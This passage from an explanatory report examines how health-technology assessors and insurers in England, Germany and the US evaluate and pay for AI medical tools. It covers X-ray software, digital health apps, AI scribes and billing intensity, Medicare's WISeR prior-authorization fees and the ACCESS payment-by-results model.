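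NICE responded by asking for evidence from the places and patients that the studies had left out. For fractures, it asked for accuracy broken down by age, sex, ethnicity, socioeconomic status and bone condition, along with set-up costs in different urgent care centres, which experts put at £1,200 to £120,000. For lung cancer, some studies had excluded poor-quality images, and NICE asked whether the software works on patients with scoliosis or severe obesity, whose X-rays are often poor.

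These demands give developers a reason to work on robustness, because the next assessment could include cases where the software fails. The effect depends on whether the studies are large enough to measure performance in each group. A study with 2,000 patients might contain only 40 with a particular bone disease, and fewer still with both the disease and a fracture. The national recommendation also does not require each hospital to show that the software works on its own patients before relying on it.

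### Germany pays before the proof

Someone has to pay for gathering the missing evidence. NICE told hospitals to fund the lung cancer software through companies, research budgets or money outside the core NHS budget. In Germany, by contrast, doctors can prescribe apps and browser programs known as digital health applications, and the statutory health insurers, which cover most of the population, may have to pay for one before its developer has proved that it works.

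The developer applies to the federal drugs and devices institute (BfArM), which has three months to examine data protection, technical quality, ease of use and evidence of a benefit. The benefit can be better health or an improvement in how care works for the patient. An app in a lower risk class can be listed provisionally while the developer completes its study, for which it normally has 12 months and at most 24. For an app in the higher class IIb, the developer must prove a benefit before the app is listed. BVMed, a medical technology industry association, says that even a provisional listing requires plausible signs of benefit, usually from collected data.

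By the end of 2025, 74 apps had entered the list, according to GKV-Spitzenverband (2026), the national association of statutory insurers. Only 14 had proof of benefit when they entered. Of the 60 provisional entries, 34 had become permanent, 16 had come off the list without proving a benefit, and 10 were still on trial. That left 58 apps on the list. Seven of the 16 removals happened in 2025, the most in any year, and a court decision led to another removal on 22 January 2026.

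The developer sets its own price for the first year. These prices have ranged from €119 to €2,077.40 and now average €544. A negotiated price applies from the 13th month. It averages €227 for the 40 apps that have one, 59% below what they charged before. Negotiations cannot finish until the trial ends, so the developer often keeps collecting the higher price and owes the difference later. If the app fails, the insurers can reclaim everything they paid from the 13th month onwards, but nothing from the first year.

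This gives developers a strong incentive to sell early. The developer of an AI app with 10,000 users in its first year at €544 each would collect €5.44 million and keep it even if the trial then showed no benefit. Other apps face price caps once they pass 2,000 users a year. Apps whose main function relies on AI are exempt, so developers have a reason to put AI at the centre of a product whether or not the AI benefits patients.

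Repayment also depends on the company surviving. A migraine app entered the list in October 2022 at €690. BfArM removed it two years later for lack of proof, and a court ordered it back on provisionally. The insurers were still paying for it when the developer entered insolvency proceedings in February 2025, and they may lose more than €10 million on that app alone. GKV-Spitzenverband, which represents the insurers, wants to end both provisional listing and free pricing. AOK-Bundesverband's *Digitale Gesundheitsanwendungen* (2026), a press release from a large group of insurers, made the same demands in August. However, 34 of the 50 provisional apps whose trials had ended did prove a benefit, and some of their developers might not have been able to afford a study without the early income.

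Since January 2026, price agreements must also make at least 20% of the payment depend on results, which is about €45 of the average negotiated price of €227. The regulation that defines the measurements, Bundesgesetzblatt's *Zweite Verordnung zur Änderung der Digitale Gesundheitsanwendungen-Verordnung* (2026), requires developers of permanently listed apps to report how long and how often patients use the app, how satisfied they are, and how they rate their own health.

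The first usage figures are due in April 2027 and the first survey results in April 2028, well after the payment rule took effect. Insurers and developers disagree on most other things, but both object to the scheme as bureaucratic and badly timed.

Usage is the easiest of these to measure and for a developer to raise, for example with more reminders. It can also mislead, because a patient who goes three weeks without using a 90-day app counts as having dropped out, even if she stopped because she had recovered. The health survey is closer to what the insurers want to buy, but patients may decline to answer, and those who improved may be more willing to respond. An average of the answers would also be unlikely to reveal a rare, serious failure.

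### When the product changes after the appraisal

An assessment describes a particular version of the software. In the fracture assessment, the product Rayvolve did worse than unaided reading, mainly because one study found its specificity to be 67 to 75%, compared with 87% for unaided staff. The company replied that the study had tested an outdated version. The committee then considered another study that found higher sensitivity and little change in specificity, and accepted that the product could be cost-effective.

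That was fair to the company, but the same argument applies to good results. Hospitals may install a newer version of a product than the one tested in any favourable study. The software in the lung cancer assessment could not learn from hospitals' images while in use, but its developers could still replace it with a new release.

NICE's main safeguard is to make its approval temporary. Companies must confirm every year that they are collecting the agreed data, and NICE can withdraw the recommendation if they are not. After two years they submit the evidence for a new decision. NICE also advises hospitals to consider this review when negotiating contract length. Frequent updates to an AI system weaken this safeguard, because pooling two years of data from many versions could hide a fault in the latest one.

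In Germany, a developer must report substantial changes to BfArM. Under the regulation published in the Bundesgesetzblatt, these include changes that significantly affect safety, functioning, quality or the proof of benefit, as well as changes to the patient group. The developer must first judge whether an update has such an effect. This may be easy for a new screen layout, but after retraining a model, a developer that tests only its average accuracy could miss new errors on unusual cases and see no reason to report the change.

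Clinical experts on the lung cancer assessment suggested another safeguard, a benchmark for software similar to the minimum standard that trainee radiologists must reach before they may report chest X-rays. The committee agreed that a specialist group should develop one. An assessor could run each new version on the same undisclosed images within hours and stop an update that performed worse. But a set of 2,000 images would have an 82% chance of containing no example of the one-in-10,000 fault.

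## What do AI tools optimize when revenue depends on bills or refusals?

Health technology assessors ask whether a product makes patients healthier, but some AI products sell well either way because they change how much an insurer pays a hospital. AI scribes help doctors record their work, which affects what they can bill. Claim-review tools help insurers decide which treatments they won't pay for.

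### How a scribe changes the bill

An AI scribe listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note, and some also suggest billing codes. In the US, office visits have several billing levels, and the note has to justify the level the doctor claims. Moving a visit up one level can bring in $10 to $40 more, according to HLTH (2026), a company that runs health-technology conferences.

Advisory Board (2026), a healthcare research firm, describes three ways an AI scribe can raise revenue. A more complete note can justify a higher billing level, and the software can suggest codes that the doctor would have left out. Neither of these provides more care, but the scribe also saves the doctor typing time, which the doctor may use to see more patients.

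Researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, studied 1,565 physicians and nearly 1.2 million outpatient visits between January 2023 and April 2025. The 698 physicians who adopted an AI scribe produced 1.81 more relative value units (the units in Medicare's fee formula) a week, an increase of 5.8% compared with the others. They also completed 0.8 more visits a week, Becker's reports in *AI scribes boost RVUs, but may increase costs*. At Medicare's 2025 rate of about $32 a unit, the additional output is worth $3,044 a year per physician. The additional visits account for the whole increase only if they averaged about 2.3 units each. If they averaged less, physicians also billed more per visit. The researchers could not tell whether the increase came from more services or from more accurate documentation and coding.

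A larger study followed 8,581 clinicians at five academic medical centres from June 2023 to August 2025. As ReachMD explains, it compared changes among the 1,809 who received a scribe with changes among those who did not. Scribe users spent 16 fewer minutes on notes per eight-hour shift, according to mHealthSpot's *AI scribes boost doctor income by at least $167 per month*. They saw 1.7% more patients a week, which brought in $167 a month. Clinicians who used the scribe at least half the time saved about three times as many minutes on notes, but they were only 32% of adopters, according to HIT Consultant. At four of the five centres, clinicians chose whether to have a scribe, so the results may partly reflect who volunteered.

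Random assignment avoids that problem. The blog post *AI scribe productivity misconception* (2026) cites a randomised trial in which one product saved about 23 seconds per note and another saved 5 seconds, which could be due to chance. Even 23 seconds per note adds up to less than eight minutes over 20 notes.

UCSF's announcement says that documentation quality did not suffer and that claim denials did not rise. But denials are a poor measure of errors in notes. When an insurer checks a claim, it looks for a note that supports the billing code. If a scribe recorded an examination that never took place, the note would support the code better than an accurate one. Counting such errors requires comparing the notes with recordings of the visits.

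### Fuller records or inflated bills?

Trilliant Health's *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing Warrants Examination* analyzed insurance claims from six large health systems that had announced their use of AI scribes. Between 2018 and 2024, visits by both new and established patients shifted towards higher-paying codes at all six. Trilliant, a health-data company, thinks the likely reason is better documentation, since a recording captures details that doctors leave out when they write notes from memory at the end of the day. But new coding rules in 2021 also let more visits qualify for higher-paying codes by putting more weight on medical decisions and total time, so the shift over the whole period can't isolate the effect of the scribes.

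TechTarget's *How AI scribes are shifting coding intensity reimbursement* gives a more worrying example from maternity care, where hospitals coded many patients with a diagnosis but never gave them a transfusion or other appropriate treatment for it. This mismatch contributed to about $22 million in additional spending in 2023 and 2024. Some patients may have had a mild form that needed no treatment, but in those cases the hospitals collected more money for a condition that did not change the patients' care.

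When a hospital's billing rises after it buys an AI scribe, the increase can include both corrected underbilling and inflation. Suppose that 40% of visits qualify for a higher code, but doctors claim it for only 30% before the purchase and 45% after. Ten percentage points of the increase correct earlier underbilling, and five are inflation. Claims data show only the total increase of 15 points. An auditor could separate the two by coding a random sample of visits from the audio, without seeing the AI's note, and comparing the results with the bills.

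Even the ten honest points cost the insurer more for care that patients were already getting. Caroline Pearson, who directs the health technology institute PHTI, told Advisory Board that investors, insurers and providers privately agree that scribes are increasing coding intensity. In an interview for *Why fee-for-service could push AI's health care costs up, not down* (Shryock, 2026), she said she would welcome AI that let doctors see more patients, but she is concerned about AI that raises the revenue from each visit without improving access or outcomes.

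Developers have a commercial reason to work on billing. Suppose a doctor has 4,000 visits a year and a scribe moves one in 20 up a billing level. If each of those 200 visits brings in an extra $10 to $40, the total is $2,000 to $8,000 a year, while the additional patients in the five-centre study brought in about $2,000. Researchers at the University of Minnesota, cited in *AI scribes boost physician RVUs* (2026), found that vendors often market scribes as a path to "higher-intensity billing". An industry commentary in HIT Consultant calls time saved on notes "at best, an indirect return" and recommends software that also does the coding. A developer that follows this advice will probably fix an omission that lowers a bill before an error that doesn't affect payment.

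### Asking Medicare first

Under prior authorization, a doctor must get an insurer's approval before treatment to be sure of payment. It is common in Medicare Advantage, the private plans that many older Americans choose, but traditional Medicare has used it for only a few services. In January 2026 Medicare began a six-year test of AI-assisted review called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction model, or WISeR. It covers Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington, with one technology company reviewing requests in each state.

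The first year's list has 13 kinds of service, including epidural steroid injections for back pain, implanted nerve stimulators and keyhole surgery for knee arthritis. In some states, the list also includes skin substitutes, which doctors apply to chronic wounds. Emergency care and inpatient-only services are exempt. CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) describes the procedure.

A doctor can send a request to the company directly or through the regional contractor that processes Medicare claims. The company should normally decide within three days, or two if a delay could seriously endanger the patient. Software may approve a request, but a clinician must review it before the company refuses it. Approval lasts 120 days. After a refusal, the doctor can resubmit as often as she likes and ask to discuss the case with a clinician who has relevant expertise. She can also treat the patient anyway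 and appeal after Medicare denies the claim. Law firm DLA Piper (2026) points out that she can't appeal until she has treated the patient and submitted a claim, so a refusal may never be appealed if the patient can't risk the bill.

A doctor who skips the request gets a review after treatment instead. The regional contractor holds the claim, the company asks for the medical records, and the doctor has 45 days to send them. Doctors can earn an exemption from both kinds of review if the company approves at least 90% of their requests, with a minimum of ten requests. The first exemptions were due to start in Washington in July 2026, according to National Law Review's *Willy Wonka and WISeR* (2026).

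### What a refusal earns

The company earns nothing for an approval. For a refusal that stands, Medicare pays it

*B × (1 − d) × 0.25 × m*

where *B* is the average Medicare spending that a refusal avoids and *d* is the share of claims for that service that Medicare already denied as medically unnecessary in 2025. The last term, *m*, depends on a quality score that reflects the accuracy and timeliness of decisions. It is 100% for scores of 85 or more, 95% for scores from 60 to 84, and 90% for anything lower. If a treatment costs Medicare $1,000 and *d* is 10%, a refusal earns $225 with a good score and $202.50 with the worst.

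The company gets no fee if it approves a resubmission within 120 days or if the doctor wins an appeal, and Medicare takes back any fee already paid. CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* argues that this encourages companies to decide correctly the first time, because they bear the cost of every resubmission and can collect only one fee per patient for each service. CMS can also withhold payment or expel a company.

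The cost of clinician reviews does more than the quality adjustment to discourage wrongful refusals. Suppose a company makes 2,000 correct refusals at $225 each and earns $450,000. It then refuses another 1,000 requests that it should have approved. Half of those doctors resubmit successfully and the other half give up, so the company is paid for 500 more refusals. Even if its quality score falls to the lowest band, it now earns $506,250 before the cost of the extra reviews. Counting resubmissions, the wrongful refusals might require 1,500 additional clinician reviews. If each review costs more than $37.50, the company loses money on the wrongful refusals. For a treatment that costs ten times as much, the break-even cost is $375 per review. The incentive to refuse wrongly is therefore greatest for expensive treatments and for patients whose doctors are unlikely to resubmit.

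Under the formula, the company also earns the same fee whether a doctor gives up on a needless operation or on a necessary one that she has no time to do the paperwork for. The guide lets companies refuse requests that contain technical errors, and its payment conditions do not exclude such refusals. According to CMS's summary, however, companies earn payment only when a request fails Medicare's coverage criteria.

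### The dispute over the first year

CMS's case starts from the opposite incentive, which is that fee-for-service pays doctors for each procedure, including those the patient does not need. The agency cites an estimate that waste accounts for about a quarter of US health spending. CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* says that unnecessary procedures can cause pain, bleeding and infection, and that WISeR enforces existing coverage rules without changing them. CMS's *Medicare Program; Implementation of Prior Authorization for Select Services* (2025) reports that some Medicare Advantage plans approved clear-cut requests almost instantly. Paying companies a share of the savings also gives them a reason to look for waste, which a flat fee per review would not.

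Use of the services fell, according to a JAMA study by Neprash and Barnett, published in October and summarised in Levin-Scherz's *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* (2026). In the first six months, epidural steroid injections fell by 7% in the six states and rose by 14% elsewhere. Use of the other services under review fell by 22%, compared with 4% elsewhere. Use of services that CMS had planned to include but left out changed little, which suggests that the reviews caused the drop. The data included patients outside Medicare, so the effect on Medicare patients was probably larger. But the effect faded in the second quarter. According to the University of Minnesota's *Medicare's prior-authorization pilot test led to an immediate drop in use*, the study also cannot determine whether patients needed the care they went without.

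Refusal rates can be read in the same two ways. In Texas, 62% of requests were approved at first and 84% after a physician's review, according to Georgetown CHIR's *CMS's WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination*. Physicians therefore approved 22 of every 38 requests that had not passed initially. This suggests both that their review changed many results and that the first step delayed a lot of care that met the rules. Medicare Advantage plans often approve more than 90% of requests, but for a different mix of services. The Texas figures exclude formal appeals, which take longer.

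The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, sued for the programme's records, which show that two companies refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months. One of them, Virtix, refused more than it approved. That could mean that the list was well chosen or that Virtix was too strict. Independent clinicians could find out which by reviewing random samples of each company's approvals and refusals. CMS audits decisions, and its results would be more informative than refusal rates. *AI-Driven Pilot Program Delays Access to Care for Americans* reports that when Think Global Health asked two of the companies about refusals, both referred the question to CMS.

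The evidence of delay is clearer. One request in EFF's records went unanswered for 83 days. *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* (Hanson, 2026) describes warning letters that CMS sent to four of the six companies between January and March. In New Jersey, 459 cases were waiting for a decision letter, some for as long as 23 days. In a survey of 16 Washington hospitals, approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures that patients used to have within about two weeks. Not all of the problems fit the theory that companies profit by refusing. The Ohio company, Innovaccer, told CMS that its software was unfinished and that it would approve every request until the software was ready, which would earn it no fees.

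Critics can also point to earlier Medicare audits that paid contractors contingency fees. DLA Piper says the resulting denials created a large backlog of appeals. In May the Government Accountability Office found that CMS should have submitted WISeR to Congress before starting it. In July the Senate voted 50 to 46 against taking up a repeal. The temporary spending law that keeps the programme running expires on December 11, 2026.

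The financial effect may be small at first. KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare's New WISeR Model* (republished by InsuranceNewsNet) notes that skin substitutes account for most of the spending on these services, and that their cost has risen mainly because of higher prices, which prior authorization does not control. But a planning document in EFF's records lists cancer treatment, MRI scans and air ambulances as possible additions. Delaying those would do more harm than delaying most of the services on the current list.

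### Software on both sides of a claim

Hospitals and insurers can each respond to the other's software by buying more of their own. CommonSpirit Health, a large hospital system, reported 7% more initial prior-authorization denials in the first nine months of its 2026 financial year than a year earlier, according to The Hertel Report's *Prior authorization troubles persist as WISeR model faces scrutiny*. The denials covered $3 billion in billed charges. Denials on that scale give a hospital good reason to buy software that writes stronger requests. If an insurer sees more polished requests and higher billing codes, it has good reason to pay for stricter review.

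Suppose an AI tool costs a hospital or an insurer $1 million a year. If only the hospital has one, it wins an additional $4 million in disputed claims. If only the insurer has one, it keeps an additional $4 million. If both have one, the tools' effects cancel out, and each side is $1 million worse off than if neither had bought. Yet each side does better by buying, whatever the other does. Patients gain only if the tools also sort necessary from unnecessary care more accurately.

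An insurer can also respond by cutting fees. If scribes raise the average bill by 3% and the insurer then pays 3% less for every visit, practices with scribes return to roughly their old income, minus the price of the software. Practices without scribes lose 3%, so they have to buy one as well.

WISeR may already show some of this. Doctors can resubmit without limit, and AI makes another submission easy to write, while the company reviewing the requests must pay for each new review. The effect may have faded in the second quarter because doctors learned what the reviewers wanted to see in a request, or because some patients had only been waiting for treatment. If doctors did learn this, the records may have become more complete or just more persuasive. A developer on either side earns money by getting past the other's software, and a persuasive request can do that as well as an accurate one.

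### Three ways to pay a medical student

*Overcoming Medical Overuse with AI Assistance* (Wang, Wei and Xue, 2024) reports an experiment in China on how payment affects the use of AI advice. In it, 120 medical students each answered 20 questions from a bank for the national licensing exam. Each question described a patient and listed five medicines, only one of which was correct. Students could choose one or two, and choosing two counted as overtreatment. They then saw a recommendation from ChatGPT, which was right about 74% of the time, and could change their answer.

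Each student worked under one of three payment schemes. The first paid 3 yuan per question regardless of the answer. The second, similar to fee-for-service, paid 2 yuan for choosing one medicine and 4 for choosing two. The third paid the student in proportion to the patient's benefit, which the researchers represented with a donation to a children's cancer charity: 8 yuan for the correct medicine alone, 6 for the correct one plus a wrong one, 2 for one wrong medicine and nothing for two wrong ones.

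| Student's pay | Overtreatment, before and after AI | Correct medicine chosen, before and after AI | Average donation in yuan, before and after AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 24.3% → 16.0% | 56.3% → 77.3% | 4.89 → 6.32 |
| More for two medicines | 58.1% → 42.9% | 67.3% → 82.5% | 4.87 → 6.09 |
| Matched to patient's benefit | 26.0% → 9.8% | 66.1% → 77.5% | 5.45 → 6.46 |

AI advice cut overtreatment by 62% when the student's interests matched the patient's, compared with 34% under flat pay and 26% when students earned more for two medicines. In percentage points, the drop was similar with matched interests (16 points) and when students earned more for two medicines (15 points), but overtreatment started much higher in the second case. The difference between matched interests and flat pay was only marginally significant.

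The advice did not cancel the effect of payment. Students who earned more for two medicines still overtreated in 43% of cases after seeing the advice, far more often than students on flat pay did before seeing any. But flat pay with AI produced a larger donation than matched pay without AI. A hospital that can't change how it pays doctors might therefore reduce overtreatment by giving them good advice.

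Some of the overtreatment was also reasonable. Under these payoffs, adding a second medicine raises the expected donation if it has more than a one-in-three chance of being correct. An unsure student could therefore help the patient by choosing two. AI may have reduced overtreatment partly by making students more confident. Everyone answered first without AI and then with it, so seeing the question twice may also have helped.

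The students had little money at stake, no real patients and no fear of lawsuits, so the percentages do not predict what doctors would do. The direction of the payment effect is more credible, because the students differed in little except how they earned their money. The experiment's larger limitation as a guide to markets is that the researchers chose the AI, which recommended a single medicine under every scheme. A clinic that earns more from two medicines could choose a product that tends to suggest a second. An experiment could test this by letting participants under each scheme pick between two AI advisers, one cautious about adding treatments and one more willing to add them, and paying each developer by how many participants chose its product.

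## Can insurers pay for results instead of use?

An insurer that pays for each use of a tool has to trust that using it makes patients healthier. It could instead measure patients' health and pay less when too few of them improve. On July 5, 2026, Medicare began a ten-year test of this approach, called Advancing Chronic Care with Effective, Scalable Solutions (ACCESS). The test is open to organisations that treat long-term conditions with the help of apps, sensors and AI. Nearly 200 were taking part at the launch, according to O'Reilly's *CMS ACCESS Model launches in July*.

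### How ACCESS pays

People in traditional Medicare can choose to enrol in ACCESS, which groups conditions into four tracks. CMS's *Model Payment Amounts and Performance Targets* sets the yearly price per patient and the health targets through 2027.

| Track | Who qualifies | First year | Later years | Main targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early heart and metabolic risk | High blood pressure, or two of: high cholesterol, obesity, prediabetes | $360 | $180 | Systolic pressure below 130 or down by 15; no obesity, or 5% weight loss; blood sugar and cholesterol targets for patients with those problems |
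| Heart, kidney and metabolic disease | Diabetes, moderate kidney disease or clogged arteries | $420 | $210 | As above, with different sugar and cholesterol limits |
| Muscle and joint pain | Pain for more than three months | $180 | None | A better score for daily function, with pain up by no more than 2 points out of 10 |
| Depression and anxiety | Either condition | $180 | $90 | A drop of 5 points on a depression questionnaire or 4 on an anxiety one, or a score that stays low |

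Patients owe 20% of these prices, but a company may waive that share if it does so for everyone. Medicare pays the other 80% and withholds half of it until the year is over. Medicare's share for a first-year patient in the early heart track is $288, so the company gets $24 a month for six months and then nothing until CMS has checked the results. This puts more money at stake than the German rule for health apps, which ties at least 20% of the price to results.

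A patient counts as a success only if the company reports every required measure on time and the patient meets every target. CMS's *Advancing Chronic Care with Effective, Scalable Solutions (ACCESS) Model Request for Applications* explains how successes become money. If *M* is Medicare's share of the price and *a* is the proportion of patients who succeed, the company earns

*M × a/0.5*

but never more than *M* or less than half of it. A company with 50% success therefore gets full payment, and one with 40% gets four-fifths. CMS can also deduct up to 25% if more than one patient in ten gets certain overlapping services elsewhere, such as a new physiotherapy assessment for the same back pain. It applies only the larger of the two deductions.

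In September 2026, CMS announced four more tracks, starting in spring 2027, for heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, substance use disorders and quitting tobacco (Vaidya, 2026, *CMS to add more chronic conditions to ACCESS model in 2027*). CMS will also pay for more than a year of treatment for chronic pain.

### What a company earns

Suppose a company has 1,000 first-year patients in the early heart track, waives their share of the price and has no deduction for overlapping services. Its income is based on CMS's actual rates, but the costs below are invented. One version of the company gives each patient two hours of a nurse's time a year at $60 an hour. The other automates most of the work and needs 20 minutes of a nurse's time per patient. Both versions spend another $60 per patient on software and equipment.

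| Patients who meet their targets | Medicare pays | Profit with nurses | Profit with automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | $288,000 | $108,000 | $208,000 |
| 30% | $172,800 | −$7,200 | $92,800 |

The automated company earns more at either level, and it can survive a bad year. Nurses might still be worth their cost if they raised the success rate within the range from 25% to 50%, where each additional success brings in $576. Additional successes above 50% bring in nothing, so a company whose nurses raised the rate from 50% to 70% would bear the full cost of that improvement. CMS's *ACCESS Technical Frequently Asked Questions* says the 50% threshold will rise with each year of participation, which would extend the range, but it stays at 50% for everyone until 2028.

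The rates pay for little staff time in any case. Medicare's $288 would buy less than five hours of the nurse's time even if the company had no other expenses. In the depression track, Medicare's share is $144 for the first year, which would buy less than an hour and a half with a therapist who costs $100 an hour. CMS set fairly flat prices partly because technology makes each additional activity cheap. PHTI concludes that the low rates give companies a strong incentive to automate. It also expects ACCESS to attract new companies more than established clinics, because participants can't bill Medicare in the usual way for the same patients.

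### Earlier attempts to pay for performance

ACCESS has no results yet because its first patients will not complete their year until July 2027. Earlier schemes mostly paid hospitals and doctors bonuses for following recommended steps, such as giving the right drug or ordering the right test.

The Premier demonstration, a Medicare scheme that began in 2003, initially paid bonuses of 1% or 2% to its best-performing hospitals. In *Public Reporting and Pay for Performance in Hospital Quality Improvement*, Lindenauer, Remus and colleagues (2007) found that over two years the scheme raised compliance with recommended care by 2.6 to 4.1 percentage points more than public reporting alone. But in *The Long-Term Effect of Premier Pay for Performance on Patient Outcomes*, Jha, Joynt and colleagues (2012) found no mortality benefit. After six years, 11.82% of patients at Premier hospitals died within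 30 days, compared with 11.74% at other hospitals.

Results for doctors were similar. In 2003 PacifiCare, a private insurer, began paying bonuses to medical groups in California but not to those in the Pacific Northwest. *Early Experience With Pay-for-Performance* (Rosenthal, Frank and colleagues, 2005) found that cervical cancer screening rose by 3.6 percentage points more in California than in the Pacific Northwest. Breast cancer screening and blood sugar testing showed no clear effect. *Can You Get What You Pay For?* (Mullen, Frank and Rosenthal, 2010) examined both care that earned bonuses and care that did not, and found neither a major improvement in quality nor a notable disruption of care.

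These bonuses were small, so the results may be a poor guide to a scheme that withholds half the payment. Britain offered family doctors far larger bonuses from 2004, but Ryan, Krinsky and colleagues (2016), in *Long-Term Evidence for the Effect of Pay-for-Performance in Primary Care on Mortality in the UK*, estimated that deaths from the targeted diseases fell by only 3.7 per 100,000 people, which could be due to chance. Barr (2026), in *VBC Risk Is Outpacing Provider Readiness, CMS Must Act*, partly blames the mixed record of American schemes on clinics that lack the data systems and staff to respond. New technology companies may respond faster, but they may also get better at meeting a target without making patients healthier.

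### Who deserves the credit?

ACCESS pays a company when its patients improve, whatever the reason. If a patient's own doctor prescribes a new blood pressure drug, the company still gets credit for the lower reading. The deduction for overlapping care covers listed services, not medicines. PHTI considers high blood pressure suitable for payment by results but warns that results are harder to credit to one tool as patients receive more treatments over time.

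Blood pressure also varies from one reading to the next. Suppose a patient's systolic pressure averages 140 all year, with a standard deviation of 10 between readings. One reading has a 16% chance of being below 130, but the lowest of four has a 50% chance. A company that can choose which of four readings to submit could therefore report success for half of such patients without treating them. In the two heart tracks, CMS accepts a final result up to 90 days before the year ends, and a later rise does not cancel the success.

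A comparison group would show how many patients would have improved anyway. CMS is randomly assigning about 10% of people who try to enrol in the first year to a control group that can't join the track for 12 months. If 50% of ACCESS patients met their targets and 35% of similar people met theirs without it, a company with 1,000 patients would have produced 150 additional successes. Medicare's $288,000 would then work out to $1,920 paid per additional success.

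CMS plans to use the control group to evaluate ACCESS as a whole, not to set each company's payment. Most companies would have too few control patients for that. With 900 patients in treatment and 100 in the control group, the margin of error on the difference is about 10 percentage points. A trial described by HFMA, an association of healthcare finance managers, shows why a comparison is still needed. Automated text messages reminded patients to check their blood pressure. Doctors changed the medicines of patients with high readings more often, but after six months blood pressure control was no better than in the comparison group.

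### Choosing patients who will succeed

CMS measures improvement from each patient's starting point, so a company does not have to avoid people with very high blood pressure. A patient who starts at 160 only needs to reach 145. But the payment is the same for simple and complicated cases. McDermott+'s *Assessing ACCESS* lists several concerns about the payments, including that they are not adjusted for how sick patients are.

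The rule that a patient must meet every target makes this worse. Everyone in the early heart track has targets for blood pressure and weight, and some also have targets for blood sugar and cholesterol. If a patient has an 80% chance of meeting each target, and the chances are independent, she meets two targets 64% of the time and all four 41% of the time. A company would earn the full $288 per patient if it treated only patients with two targets, but $236 if it treated only patients with four, who would probably also take more work.

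Companies can advertise directly to patients, and they may propose medical exclusions for CMS to approve, though they can't exclude an entire condition. They have a reason to look for people who are comfortable with apps, because someone who stops responding counts as a failure. Patients whose measures are all on target already are even easier to succeed with. According to the request for applications, a company can earn the full first-year price for keeping them there if another clinician refers them to either heart track.

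PacifiCare's bonuses had a related weakness. Rosenthal and colleagues found that the medical groups already above the threshold improved least but received the largest share of the money.

### Harms that the targets leave out

A company could reach a blood pressure target by giving too much medicine, which can cause fainting and falls. Suppose more aggressive software raises the success rate from 40% to 50% among 1,000 patients but causes five more serious falls. The company earns another $57,600. If hospital care for each fall costs Medicare $30,000, Medicare pays $150,000, and none of it comes out of the company's fee.

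CMS says it will look for signs of excessive treatment in claims and clinical data, and it can remove a company that persistently overtreats. Each company must have a medical director and a written patient safety plan. But the payment formula counts a patient who suffers a serious injury the same as one whose weight didn't change. A patient who becomes too ill to stay in the programme and enters a hospice is dropped from the calculation.

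*Effect of Financial Incentives on Incentivised and Non-Incentivised Clinical Activities* (Doran, Kontopantelis and colleagues, 2011) found that British family doctors improved the care that earned payments, but that this led to small losses in care that did not. This fits the multitasking argument better than the PacifiCare results do, perhaps because the British payments were larger.

Unmeasured harm matters more if the products are new. Under a pilot linked to ACCESS, the FDA can let companies use certain digital devices before it has authorised them, if patients give additional consent and the manufacturer collects performance data. That data could reveal problems the health targets miss, but it will not change the payment.

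Some harms are too rare or develop too slowly for any one-year scheme to detect. One company may have too few patients to reveal a rare dosing error, just as a typical study can miss a rare fault in X-ray software. Paying for fewer strokes instead of lower blood pressure would tie payment more closely to what patients care about, but the results would mostly reflect chance. If 1% of patients have a stroke each year and a tool prevents a fifth of those strokes, a study would need about 35,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Blood pressure is a reasonable substitute because it changes within months and high pressure causes strokes, but measuring it won't detect strokes that the treatment failed to prevent.

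### Which safeguards would help?

ACCESS already has versions of several safeguards, though some affect a company's reputation and not its income. CMS will list each company's results, adjusted for patients' risk, in a public directory. It could adjust payment the same way by comparing successes with the number expected for that mix of patients. Simple and complicated cases would then be about equally attractive to companies. Companies might respond by recording more diagnoses, as hospitals have done after buying AI scribes, so CMS would have to check the diagnoses too.

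CMS may audit companies at random or because their data look unusual. How well audits deter cheating depends on the penalty. A false success can be worth $576, so if audits catch one in 20, a company still profits from cheating unless it loses at least $11,520 for each one caught. For blood pressure, auditors would need all the readings from the patient's device, because a company could submit a genuine reading that was the best of many. CMS accepts self-reported data from patients only for weight and questionnaires.

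Withholding money is simpler than recovering it, as German insurers found when the maker of a migraine app became insolvent. But half the payment is guaranteed, so a company with no successes would still collect $144 per patient, although CMS could expel it. Withholding a larger share would protect Medicare better but be harder on small companies, which have to pay their staff for a year before they know what they have earned.

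PHTI recommends lowering prices as costs fall, and CMS can do this by adjusting the ACCESS rates each year for gains in productivity. If it cut them by 2% a year, the $360 price would fall to about $300 after nine years. This would pass some of the savings from automation to taxpayers. It would also reduce the time a company could afford to spend on patients whom the software handles badly, unless CMS paid for that time separately.

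### The "better than today" standard

In November 2026 CMS published an eight-page roadmap for AI in health care. Bettelheim reports that it calls for a "better than today" standard of safety and effectiveness and proposes payment by results for AI used in chronic disease management, prevention, screening and lifestyle coaching. The administration also wants to extend ACCESS to primary care and test other payment methods with the states in Medicaid. AI would start with lower-risk uses and gain more autonomy if the evidence supported it. These plans are separate from the new outpatient category, Software as a Medical Service, which still pays for use.

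The roadmap says that AI can invent facts or work less well for some groups, but that those risks should be weighed against the delays, uneven quality and avoidable errors of existing care. For example, fewer than one in four American adults with high blood pressure have it under control, according to PHTI, and refusing an imperfect tool would leave many of the others at risk of a stroke. A federal official quoted in Fierce Healthcare's *At CTA event, federal officials outline AI ambitions as clinicians debate risks* said reporting should be limited to what is needed to show that the technology works, causes no harm and is better than today's care.

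Jesse Ehrenfeld, a past president of the American Medical Association, objected at the same event that some cases need a doctor's judgement, even when the task is only to renew a prescription. A good average can hide such cases. Suppose that, with existing care, 1,000 of every 100,000 patients have a stroke each year. Software that adjusts their medicine reduces this to 900 but also makes 40 dosing errors that cause serious injury. Strokes and serious injuries together fall by 6%, so the software is better overall than existing care. But if all 40 errors affect the 5,000 patients with kidney disease, whose strokes fall from 50 to 45 a year, the total for that group rises from 50 to 85.

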